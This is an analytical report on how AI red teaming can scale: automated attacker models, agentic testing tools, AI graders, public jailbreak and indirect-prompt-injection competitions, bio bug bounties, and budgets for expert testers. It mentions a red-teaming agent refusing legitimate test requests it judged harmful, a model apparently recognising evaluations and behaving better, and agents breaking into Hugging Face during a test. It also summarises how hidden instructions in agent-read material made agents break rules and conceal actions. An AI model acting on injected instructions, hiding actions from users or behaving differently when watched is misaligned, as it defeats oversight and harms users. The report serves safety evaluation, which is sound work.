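*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI tried to reward novelty directly. A language model first produced many specific goals, partly by rewriting attacks that people had made in earlier research. Each goal came with a yes-or-no question that a grader could use to check whether an attack had achieved it. The attacker model then made several attempts at each goal. Its reward depended on whether the attack succeeded and, after the first attempt, on how much its style differed from earlier attempts.

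The table shows results for attempts to get unsafe text from GPT-4 Turbo. A higher variety score means the attacks differed more in style.

| How OpenAI trained the attacker | Success according to a general harm filter | Variety of style | Achieved the assigned goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack training | 1% | 0.67 | — |
| Reward for success alone | 96% | 0.05 | 0% |
| Reward for specific goals and staying close to an example | 89% | 0.31 | 15% |
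| The same, plus a reward for new styles | 79% | 0.48 | 3% |

The attacker with the highest success rate, 96%, achieved none of its assigned goals. OpenAI had rewarded it only for producing text that the general filter classified as harmful. Someone who saw only the success rate could easily think that the attacker had succeeded at hundreds of different tasks. Variety is also difficult to score. Beutel and colleagues found that one rival method's attacks scored as varied but looked fairly uniform to human readers.

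### Agents that run the whole test

Automated red teaming used to require somebody to choose the attack methods, connect the software and sort the results. Dreadnode, a security firm, has built an AI agent that does this from a goal written in ordinary English. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes using the agent to test Meta's model Llama Scout. In about three hours, and without the operator writing any code, the agent ran 674 attacks made up of 7,727 trials. About 85% of the attacks succeeded, and the software labelled 232 findings critical.

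The three hours covered only some of the available attacks and types of harm. Dheekonda and colleagues say a full assessment would take days, compared with weeks by hand. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* adds that success against Llama Scout, a mid-size model from April 2025, is weak evidence about current frontier models.

Nobody has formally compared the agent with expert testers. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better at long, subtle reasoning, at inventing new combinations of attacks, and in areas with few past attacks to learn from.

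The agent also sometimes refuses to test because the model that runs it interprets the operator's request as harmful. Dreadnode used Kimi 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, partly to avoid this problem. Dreadnode's tests for weapons and child safety are still unfinished. A developer can use an attacking model without safeguards, as OpenAI did in 2024, but an outside tester may have to use a less capable one. Automation may therefore help outsiders least in fields where experts are already hard to find.

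### Who chooses the threat?

Dreadnode's operator still had to decide what to test. A model can produce a long list of goals, but it needs instructions, which affect the results. In simulations, Feffer and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named a broad danger or one very specific harm than when they named something in between. They conclude that the people who write the instructions effectively decide which risks an exercise can find.

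OpenAI has observed that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or invent new ones that don't work. Practitioners therefore tend to want people to provide the first examples in a new field, as Anthropic does. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's outside assessments, said in a 2024 talk, *Red Teaming AI Systems*, that automated tests are valuable but people are still essential for finding novel risks.

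Pairing a person with an AI system helps only if the person contributes some knowledge. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a team that gave its AI system only the original text of a hacking challenge. The system did no better than fully autonomous agents had.

Models now outscore virologists on some tests, so they might think of dangers the virologists would miss. This is the strongest reason to doubt the need for human experts here. In software, it already seems plausible that models could find dangers experts miss, because an agent can try its idea and see whether it works. In biology, somebody has to decide whether a proposed danger is real without carrying it out. A model could add to an expert's list of dangers, but the expert would still have to remove the bad suggestions.

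### Can an AI system judge the answers?

Graders work best when an expert can break her judgement into small questions. For benzoic acid, the chemist might ask separately about the amount of water, the cooling and the rinse. These questions form a scoring guide, or rubric, that a model can apply to thousands of procedures. Beutel and colleagues' graders used a similar method and took the probability of a "yes" as the score.

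A rubric, like an answer key, misses any mistake its author didn't anticipate, such as drying the crystals in an oven that is too hot. Experts can therefore doubt a response that gets a perfect score, as SecureBio's reviewers did with one of GPT-6 Astra's.

#### What does agreement with experts mean?

A grader's rate of agreement with experts can be misleading when dangerous answers are rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 answers are dangerous, and the grader catches 18 of them but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless answers, or about 200. It agrees with a perfect expert 98% of the time. A grader that never flagged anything would miss all 20 dangerous answers but agree with the expert 99.8% of the time.

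With the working grader, the expert would still read only about 218 answers instead of 10,000. However, only 8% of those would be dangerous, and she would never see the two dangerous answers that the grader missed. Checking a random sample of 300 unflagged answers wouldn't help much, because there would be about a 94% chance that it included neither of them. Developers should therefore report how many dangerous answers a grader catches, preferably on a set that experts have filled with difficult cases.

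Most of the evidence on how AI graders compare with experts in dangerous fields is indirect. AISI's laboratory checks on its AI graders are a better standard than opinion, but nobody could use them for the most dangerous answers. Expert opinion is also an imperfect standard. In Anthropic's 2022 study, human reviewers agreed only weakly about which attacks had succeeded, so no grader could have agreed closely with all of them. Dheekonda and colleagues accept that AI graders have the same kinds of bias and failure as the models they grade. The researchers let people override a score, which they say reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

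#### Critics that help a person judge

An AI critic points out possible mistakes in an answer so that a person can judge it better. Suppose a generalist is about to approve the procedure that dries benzoic acid at 110 °C. If a critic warns her that the compound can turn to vapour at that temperature, she can check this in a chemistry handbook and reject the procedure, even though she would never have thought of the problem herself.

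A critic helps the generalist much less if she can't check its objections herself, or if it raises twenty objections and only one matters, which is roughly what happened with the AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment. If the critic finds nothing wrong, she may also become more confident than she should be.

A developer could test an AI critic by planting mistakes in good answers and counting how many of the mistakes people catch with and without its help. The test would be useful, but it would only cover mistakes somebody already knows about, and experts are most needed to find the ones nobody has thought of.

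### Shared blind spots and recognisable tests

Adding graders helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three graders each miss 10% of dangerous answers, and the majority decides. The group misses only 2.8% if their mistakes are independent, but still misses 10% if they all miss the same answers. In the second case, their unanimous verdict also looks more convincing than it should.

Similar models are likely to make some of the same mistakes. In Perez and colleagues' experiment, the attacker, the target and the grader all came from the Gopher family. Dreadnode used Kimi 2.5 both to write attacks and to judge the answers. If a model used for both tasks doesn't recognize that a subject is dangerous, it may neither write attacks about it nor flag harmful answers. Using models from different companies should help, but they may have been trained on many of the same texts.

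The target may also recognise that it is being tested, as Astra's written reasoning often suggested during Apollo's evaluation. Thousands of prompts in the same style probably make a test easier to recognise. If the model behaves better because it recognises the test, the grader will record good behaviour that may not continue with real users. An expert can make her questions sound more like ordinary work, but Apollo's experience suggests that even skilled evaluators don't always avoid the problem.

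### What the public found at DEF CON

At DEF CON 2023 in Las Vegas, organisers invited people to attack models from leading companies. *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, a White House post by Mislove (2023), called this the first public red-teaming event of its kind. More than 2,200 people took part over two and a half days, including 220 community college students. They sent 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*, whose headline rounds up the number of messages.

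OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) describes an event that tested eight models for problems with accuracy, privacy and harm to society. KQED reported that participants could earn 20 points for getting a model to defame a celebrity and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group. Participants didn't need expert training in a field such as chemistry to recognise either problem.

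Rumman Chowdhury, who helped organise the event, told ITPro Today that the public brings a wider range of perspectives than a typical professional red team. This is a good reason to involve the public in testing for bias, because people from different places may notice different insults or stereotypes. It is less relevant to long technical tests. The average conversation at the event had about nine messages, which is hardly enough for a virologist to question a model through a whole experiment. According to CyberScoop, the event exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems and showed that building a red-teaming industry would be hard.

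In 2024 the organisers of DEF CON's generative AI red-teaming challenge asked participants for major flaws that the model's published description had missed, instead of isolated jailbreaks. This gave participants more say in what to look for, which is part of the expert's job. The prize for the best single submission still went to a professional researcher, a research fellow at CSET, who wrote about it in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* praised the event's attention to process and rigour.

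Organisers can also help non-experts test better by giving them templates for writing prompts, which improved their performance in research cited by *Organization Matters*. But a template for questioning a model does not help testers tell whether its answer is correct.

### Two million attacks for prize money

Larger competitions have since focused on AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by the security company Gray Swan AI and AISI, describes a month-long competition in spring 2025 in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Participants tried to make simulated assistants break their rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. The prizes came to $171,800, or less than $3 for each successful attack.

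Few expert teams could have tried so many attacks. Participants got every model to break its rules in every type of task, and attacks from the competition also worked on newer models that weren't included. Participants succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when they hid instructions in material that the agent read, such as a web page, but in only 5.7% when they addressed the agent directly. Security specialists already knew about both kinds of attack, but the competition let them measure the difference across many models.

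AI systems judged the attacks first, and government experts could review appeals. Appeals were better at correcting wrongly rejected attacks than wrongly accepted ones, because participants had little reason to challenge a decision in their favour. The organisers later used a stricter AI judge to choose attacks for a reusable test.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed results from a follow-up competition with fewer people. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. All the attacks used hidden instructions, and in most tasks they also had to make the agent conceal from its user what it had done. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates probably exaggerate the danger of any single attack in ordinary use, since participants could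 see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

A few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical successful attacks, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A company can therefore use a public competition to find a few talented attackers it would never have thought to hire.

The most valuable attacks were also rare. Dziemian and colleagues reran 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and found that their success rates on the other models ranged from 44% to 81%. None of the rerun attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A developer with a well-protected model could learn more from those 44 attacks than from thousands of easy successes against other models.

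Successes kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks. The organisers planned to repeat the competition with new models and tasks. Reflection AI lists further rounds through August 2026 and says it is sponsoring a larger three-week contest with other developers.

These competitions needed little domain expertise because software could often check whether an agent had taken the forbidden action. The organisers of the 2025 competition call its participants "expert red-teamers", but the relevant expertise was in attacking AI systems. A contest to find dangerous laboratory advice would still need somebody with domain expertise to judge the advice.

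### What a biology bounty buys

OpenAI has offered rewards for breaking its biological safeguards since July 2025, when its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited applications to test ChatGPT Agent. Participants had to find a universal jailbreak that would defeat a ten-level challenge. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to all ten questions, or $10,000 for the first team to do it with several prompts.

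In *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025), OpenAI invited people with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. A security specialist could take part without being a biologist. OpenAI had already chosen the questions, so participants mainly replaced the people who write attacks. Someone with biological knowledge still had to decide what to ask and recognise a satisfactory answer.

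A bounty's terms also affect what the developer can learn. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first jailbreak that worked on all five of its questions, with smaller awards at the company's discretion. Someone who found a different weakness a day later could not count on being paid. These terms encourage people to work quickly but give them less reason to report everything they find.

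In July 2026 OpenAI turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, *Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). For a participant who expects to spend 40 hours and has a 5% chance of winning, the increase raises the average payment from about $31 an hour to $62.50. This might attract more skilled people, though many specialists would still prefer a guaranteed fee. An unclaimed prize, like any unsuccessful search, would be weak evidence that a model was safe.

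### Hundreds of findings still need a judge

If an expert spent ten minutes on each of the 232 findings that Dreadnode's software labelled critical, she would need about 39 hours to review three hours of automated testing. Some findings may be mistakes by the grader, and others may be real but harmless in the way a company uses the model. Help Net Security expects sorting such findings to become the more valuable skill.

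The number of successful attacks doesn't show how serious they are. Suppose an automated red-teaming system gets 500 answers about a purification method the model is supposed to withhold, all copied from an ordinary textbook, while a biologist gets one answer that solves a problem known to have stopped skilled attackers. The biologist's finding could matter far more, but a dashboard might show 500 critical findings from the automated system and one from her. Severity scores would help only if the person or model assigning them could distinguish between the two kinds of finding.

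Developers can automate some of the response. Anthropic has used one model to generate attacks and then trained another to resist them, repeating the process to look for new weaknesses. For insults or obvious scams, training against every example may take less work than ranking them. In biology, the same approach could make a model refuse to help with legitimate research, so somebody has to decide whether the protection justifies those refusals.

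People also have to decide who should see the findings. Dheekonda and colleagues published harmful answers from Llama Scout word for word, and Dheekonda told Help Net Security that he had not coordinated this with Meta first. He said the work was meant to raise awareness. That may be a reasonable aim, but before publication, someone who understands how much the answers would help an attacker should weigh that risk against it.

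## How can testing keep up with model releases?

Developers can save the most expert time by running full red-teaming campaigns only on models that differ from earlier ones in important ways. They can also use that time better by booking experts before a model is ready. Certification and training could add testers later, but both would first take up some of current testers' time. Delaying a release gives testers longer, but a model can cause harm inside the company that built it before it is released.

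### An illustrative budget

Suppose a developer tests every new model in six fields, such as biology, chemistry and cyber security. Ten experts in each field spend 40 hours on each model, and the developer releases eight models a year. The total is 6 × 10 × 40 × 8 = 19,200 expert hours a year.

Each of the 60 specialists would work 320 hours, or eight weeks. If five developers drew on the same 60 people, each specialist would spend 40 of about 48 working weeks a year testing AI models, which is nearly a full-time job.

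The figures in this example are invented, but the size of the team is realistic. OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red teamers on GPT-4o in 2024. Together they spoke 45 languages, and they tested in four phases from early March to late June. If 100 of them had each worked 24 hours, they would have matched the 2,400 hours budgeted here for one release.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

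| Assumption | Total hours, one developer | Weeks per specialist, one developer | Weeks per specialist, five developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 19,200 | 8 | 40 |
| 4 releases a year | 9,600 | 4 | 20 |
| 12 releases a year | 28,800 | 12 | 60 |
| 16 hours per expert | 7,680 | 3.2 | 16 |
| 80 hours per expert | 38,400 | 16 | 80 |
| 12 fields, with 60 more experts | 38,400 | 8 | 40 |
| 20 experts per field, sharing the same work | 19,200 | 4 | 20 |

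Doubling the number of releases, the hours per expert or the number of fields has the same effect on the total, but the hours probably matter most because they could vary most. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, while its six researchers at OpenAI will have four months, or nearly 700 hours each, which is almost 30 times as long. The number of releases is unlikely to vary by that much.

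Fees are a smaller obstacle. At an assumed $200 an hour, the base case would cost each developer $3.84 million a year. The total for five developers would be $19.2 million, a little over a quarter of what donors promised METR in six months of 2026.

### How often do new models arrive?

Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of what models can do. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days. The lead then changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, a little over seven times a year, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the index's margin of error.

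These are leaders across the whole industry, but a single developer can release models just as often. Epoch's data include at least nine Anthropic models released in the year to 9 June 2026, and in two cases one model came out only 12 days after another. Eight releases a year is therefore a reasonable assumption, although some of the nine were smaller models that may have needed less testing.

Releases also come in clusters. Anthropic, xAI, Alibaba, Moonshot, OpenAI and DeepSeek all released models between 16 and 24 April 2026. Suppose a shared team tests one model at a time, each test takes a week, and requests arrive at random. If testing fills a share *ρ* of the team's year, the average wait before a test begins is *ρ*/(2(1 − *ρ*)) weeks. With 40 tests in a 48-week year, the average wait would be two and a half weeks. With 24 tests, it would be half a week, so a moderate saving in work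 can greatly shorten the wait. Developers could shorten it further by booking ahead, if they kept to their dates.

Some testers now get days instead of weeks with a new model, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Several groups often share one connection to the model and soon reach its usage limit, a problem that hiring more experts would not fix. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that tests are short and access is limited because the arrangement is voluntary. Companies choose whether to give access, so evaluators have to "stay on their good side".

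Models may also change more between one test and the next. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR used internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks, longer than the median model stayed at the top of Epoch's index.

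### Cheap screening first

A developer can run automated tests on every new version and call in experts only for fields where the results look worrying. Ahmad and colleagues expected automation to direct people's time in this way. If the average release needed experts in two of the six fields, expert time would fall from 19,200 hours to 6,400.

Automated tests have to be hard enough to separate one model from another. If every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the test, Amin Karbasi of Cisco told Axios. Harder tests can be expensive. A client asked Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, for a hacking test built on serious software flaws that nobody has published. He would have to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

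Twenty such flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, enough to pay for 5,000 to 10,000 expert hours at $200 an hour. The flaws would become less useful for testing as soon as somebody published them. One frontier developer told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would avoid the cost, but it would put other people's systems at risk.

Automated tests have the blind spots described earlier, so a developer could also have experts examine one field per release even when the screen finds nothing. This would add at most 3,200 hours a year, and rotating through the fields would cover all six within six releases.

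### Testing only what changed

If experts have already tested a similar model, they can concentrate on what is new, such as extra training data, tools or safeguards. Europe's Code of Practice allows something similar for models that are no riskier than an accepted predecessor. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's earlier risk report, so presumably neither organisation had to start again.

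This approach seems to suit many releases. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, from The Decoder, describes the recent steps between leading models as more frequent but smaller. If two of a developer's eight releases get the full 2,400 hours and the other six get 600 each, the total falls by 56%, to 8,400 hours, and each specialist works three and a half weeks a year for each developer.

CSET suggests measuring edit distance, the number of changes that turn one piece of text into another, as a low-effort way to compare safeguards between versions. If a prompt that defeated the old version needs many more changes to defeat the new one, the safeguard has probably improved against that kind of attack. The measurement would miss an attack based on a completely different idea.

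CSET also proposes that developers define what a model may do, instead of listing everything it may not do. This could greatly reduce the testing an airline's booking assistant needs. It works poorly for general-purpose models, because people use them for almost anything.

Small improvements can add up over several releases. If each of six releases is 3% better than the one before, the last is 19% better than the original model. Developers should therefore compare a new model with the last one that experts tested fully, as well as with its immediate predecessor.

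A new model can also behave very differently from the old one. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at leaving decoy targets alone, but the next change could be for the worse. CSET adds that changing the red team can change the results, so a developer comparing two models should keep some of the same testers.

### Panels on retainer

A developer could pay experts to keep time free for testing its models. It would complete the contracts and security checks and teach the experts to use its tools in advance, so they could start as soon as a model was ready. OpenAI's Red Teaming Network of 2023 was an early version of this, but its members could give far less than the 320 hours a year in the budget. In 2025 OpenAI listed stable funding as one of the requirements for outside assessment.

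Hiring one specialist for 320 hours at $200 an hour would cost $64,000. A developer that wanted specialists available at short notice might have to reserve twice the hours it used, which would raise the cost to $128,000 each, or about $7.7 million for all 60.

Retainers don't increase the number of virologists, and one developer's exclusive panel may leave a rival without expert testers. Panel members may also come to depend on the fee or keep repeating attacks they know. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, its rules for embedded assessors cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. A standing panel would need similar rules. Replacing 12 of the 60 members each year would bring in new ideas while keeping enough existing members to compare models.

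### Do shared pools weaken independence?

Developers could also share testers. A separate organisation would recruit, vet and pay them, then assign them to whichever developer had a model ready to test. A biologist would then not have to pass security checks at five companies. In 2024 Anthropic asked governments to fund independent bodies that could partner with developers. These bodies would do much of the same work. The practitioner's essay *Red-teaming* recommends learning from cyber security, where companies exchange warnings about attacks through organisations set up for the purpose.

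Present contracts would limit what testers in a shared pool could take from one developer to another. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published treat an assessor's own work as confidential and generally forbid using it for anything except the job for OpenAI. A biologist who devised a test for an unreleased OpenAI model would apparently need permission to try it on an Anthropic model.

People disagree about what independence requires. An expert whose testing income comes from one company could lose all of it by writing an unwelcome report. If five companies contributed equally to a testing pool, losing one would cut its income by only a fifth. The pool could also refuse one developer's unreasonable terms and keep testing for the others.

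However, a shared pool of testers could give every developer the same blind spot. Suppose five separate panels each have a 10% chance of missing a danger that all the companies' models share. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 10 for a single shared panel. Separate panels have this advantage only if a panel that finds the danger tells the other companies.

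Evaluators can also depend on developers without being paid by them. METR takes no money for its evaluations, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams still had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has taken a strong interest in AI risk. A pool that recruited mainly from one community would invite the same criticism.

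A pool of testers probably strengthens independence if developers pay a fixed annual fee, the pool chooses who does each test, and it can publicly report a developer's refusal to cooperate. If developers instead pay for each test and choose their own testers from the pool's list, the pool does little more than supply staff.

### Government experts for classified fields

Some tests need people with access to secret information. Anthropic said in 2024 that much of the expertise on national security risks would be found in government agencies. Agency staff could test a model for dangerous nuclear knowledge and tell the developer whether the model needed stronger safeguards, without revealing which answers were correct.

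US Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, sets up a classified process to decide which AI systems are "covered frontier models" based on their cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The National Security Agency runs the tests. A model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking might not qualify. The order also asks developers to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive them.

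The review is voluntary, although Tom's Hardware reports that an early draft would have made it mandatory. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that companies could come to feel obliged to accept such review periods. Thirty days is more than half the time that a typical leading model has stayed on top, so waiting for the full period would hurt a developer commercially.

The government would also have to find the staff. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote in November that technical expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government was trying to catch up. The order may help by widening a federal hiring route for cyber security specialists. For nuclear tests, an agency could pair a weapons scientist with someone who knows how to question a model, as Anthropic paired biologists with AI specialists for its crop disease exercise.

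Outsiders can't check classified results. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) objects that the order has the same authority set the standard and judge models against it, and gives no criteria for trusted partners. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. These centres could give a second opinion without making the secrets public, but they would recruit from the same small group of cleared experts.

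### Would certification shrink the supply first?

Anthropic proposed certifying organisations that red team AI systems according to shared technical standards. *Red-teaming* makes a related case for professional qualifications like those in cyber security.

Certificates could speed up hiring, but making them compulsory could worsen the shortage at first. Suppose only 40 of the 60 specialists in the budget obtain one in the first year. Each would have to work 12 weeks for one developer instead of eight, so five developers would need 60 weeks from each specialist, which is more than a year. If 15 more people qualified each year, the pool would take two years to exceed its original size.

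Supporters of certification can reply that some of the 20 who dropped out may have been poor testers, so the loss would be smaller than it looks. That depends on whether the examination measures the right skills. A good security tester could fail questions about paperwork, and a virologist who tests models for a few weeks a year might not bother to take the examination.

A voluntary certificate would avoid most of the early loss. Organisations could also hold the certificate for their teams, as Anthropic's proposal implies. A certified firm could then bring in an uncertified chemist and supervise her handling of the model, and she would not need to become a professional red teamer.

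### Paid training

Paid fellowships and apprenticeships would let people learn to test models without working for free. The Federation of American Scientists drew 3,700 applicants for its 2026 AI safety fellowships. The fellowships are in public policy, so the number is better evidence of interest in the field than of ability to test models. CSET suggests that public red-teaming events can also build expertise.

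Training new testers would first take time from the experts already in short supply. If 20 trainees each need two hours of an expert's time a week for 48 weeks, that takes 1,920 hours, or 10% of those budgeted. Paying each trainee $100,000 would add $2 million. If half of the trainees then became testers and each worked 320 hours a year, they would supply 3,200 hours annually, making up for the experts' time within a year.

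This calculation works best for people learning to attack safeguards or apply a scoring guide. Where a test needs deep knowledge of a field, it is quicker to find experienced scientists and teach them to test AI.

### What has become of the earlier proposals?

Anthropic made five proposals to policymakers in June 2024. CSET published its recommendations in 2025, after a workshop with people from universities, government and companies. Voluntary access for outsiders has advanced further than common standards.

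| Proposal | From | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fund NIST to develop red-teaming standards | Anthropic | Its AI centre, CAISI, tests some models, but evaluators were still calling for standards in September |
| Fund government and non-profit testers | Anthropic | British and American institutes test models, while METR relies on donations |
| Certify red-teaming organisations | Anthropic | California has created a voluntary credential for verification organisations, which have a different job |
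| Let vetted outsiders test models | Anthropic | Several developers do so by agreement |
| Tie development and release to test results | Anthropic | California makes developers follow their published frameworks, but they can weaken them |
| Test models with and without safeguards | CSET | OpenAI arranged this for outside biology and cyber tests of GPT-5 |
| Test whole systems, and do so regularly | CSET | CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent as a product, and METR plans periodic reviews |
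| Share methods and collect best practices | CSET | System cards describe more, but often omit testers' hours and backgrounds |
| Consider liability or narrow regulation | CSET | California has sued OpenAI, and Illinois will fine developers that skip audits |

Anthropic has followed its own advice unevenly. It admitted outside evaluators in 2026, but it also dropped its pledge to pause, which weakened the link between testing and release that it had asked others to make.

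Evaluation teams need both funding and access to AI companies. A contributor to Tech Policy Press who helped assemble one such team recalls that it needed to work inside the leading companies but had neither.

Liability, an idea CSET raises, could reach companies that ignore voluntary standards. But CSET points out that harm from a model's answers is hard to measure, and that a company could test more thoroughly to avoid lawsuits while keeping its methods private.

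### Should a release wait for its testers?

A developer could postpone a release until the experts had finished testing. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged the whole industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. A company that delayed alone could put itself at a considerable disadvantage, because a three-week delay would take up 43% of the seven weeks that a typical leader stays ahead.

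Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, are unsure whether deliberately slowing AI development would do more good than harm. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they propose first defining the level of automated AI research that would be dangerous. If a company crossed that level, they would encourage it to move resources from its riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They also want any policy to avoid putting careful companies at a disadvantage, which a purely voluntary delay would do.

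Apollo Research objects instead that release may be the wrong moment to focus on. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", as Axios reported. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that examining the final version could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier.

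He is right about models that misbehave on their own. His argument is weaker for misuse, because while only the developer has access to a model, nobody can use it for help with a pathogen unless they work for the developer or steal the model. Delaying a release for a biology test can therefore still be worthwhile, but tests for uncontrolled behaviour need to start during training.

CSET recommends that developers try a model with a small group of users before releasing it to everyone, as software companies do. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, an early-access programme for Claude Mythos, worked in a similar way, according to Tom's Hardware. A limited release gives experts more time and shows them how people use the model, though vetted partners are unlikely to include the attackers the experts worry about.

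The best argument for tying release dates to testing capacity is that it would give developers a reason to increase that capacity. A shortage of virologists matters little to a company that can release on schedule without one, but a company that had to wait would be more willing to pay a $7.7 million retainer. However, a large company might then sign most of the virologists to exclusive contracts and slow its rivals. The rule would need either a shared pool of testers or limits on exclusive contracts.

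A developer would also need to define when testing is finished. A fixed number of hours would be easy to enforce, but could delay a harmless update and still be too short for a major new model. The developer could instead name, before testing begins, the few questions experts must answer before release, such as whether a jump in biology scores means the model could give an attacker practical help. If it couldn't find anyone to answer that question in time, it could release the model with answers about advanced biology blocked, provided stress tests showed the block was hard to defeat.
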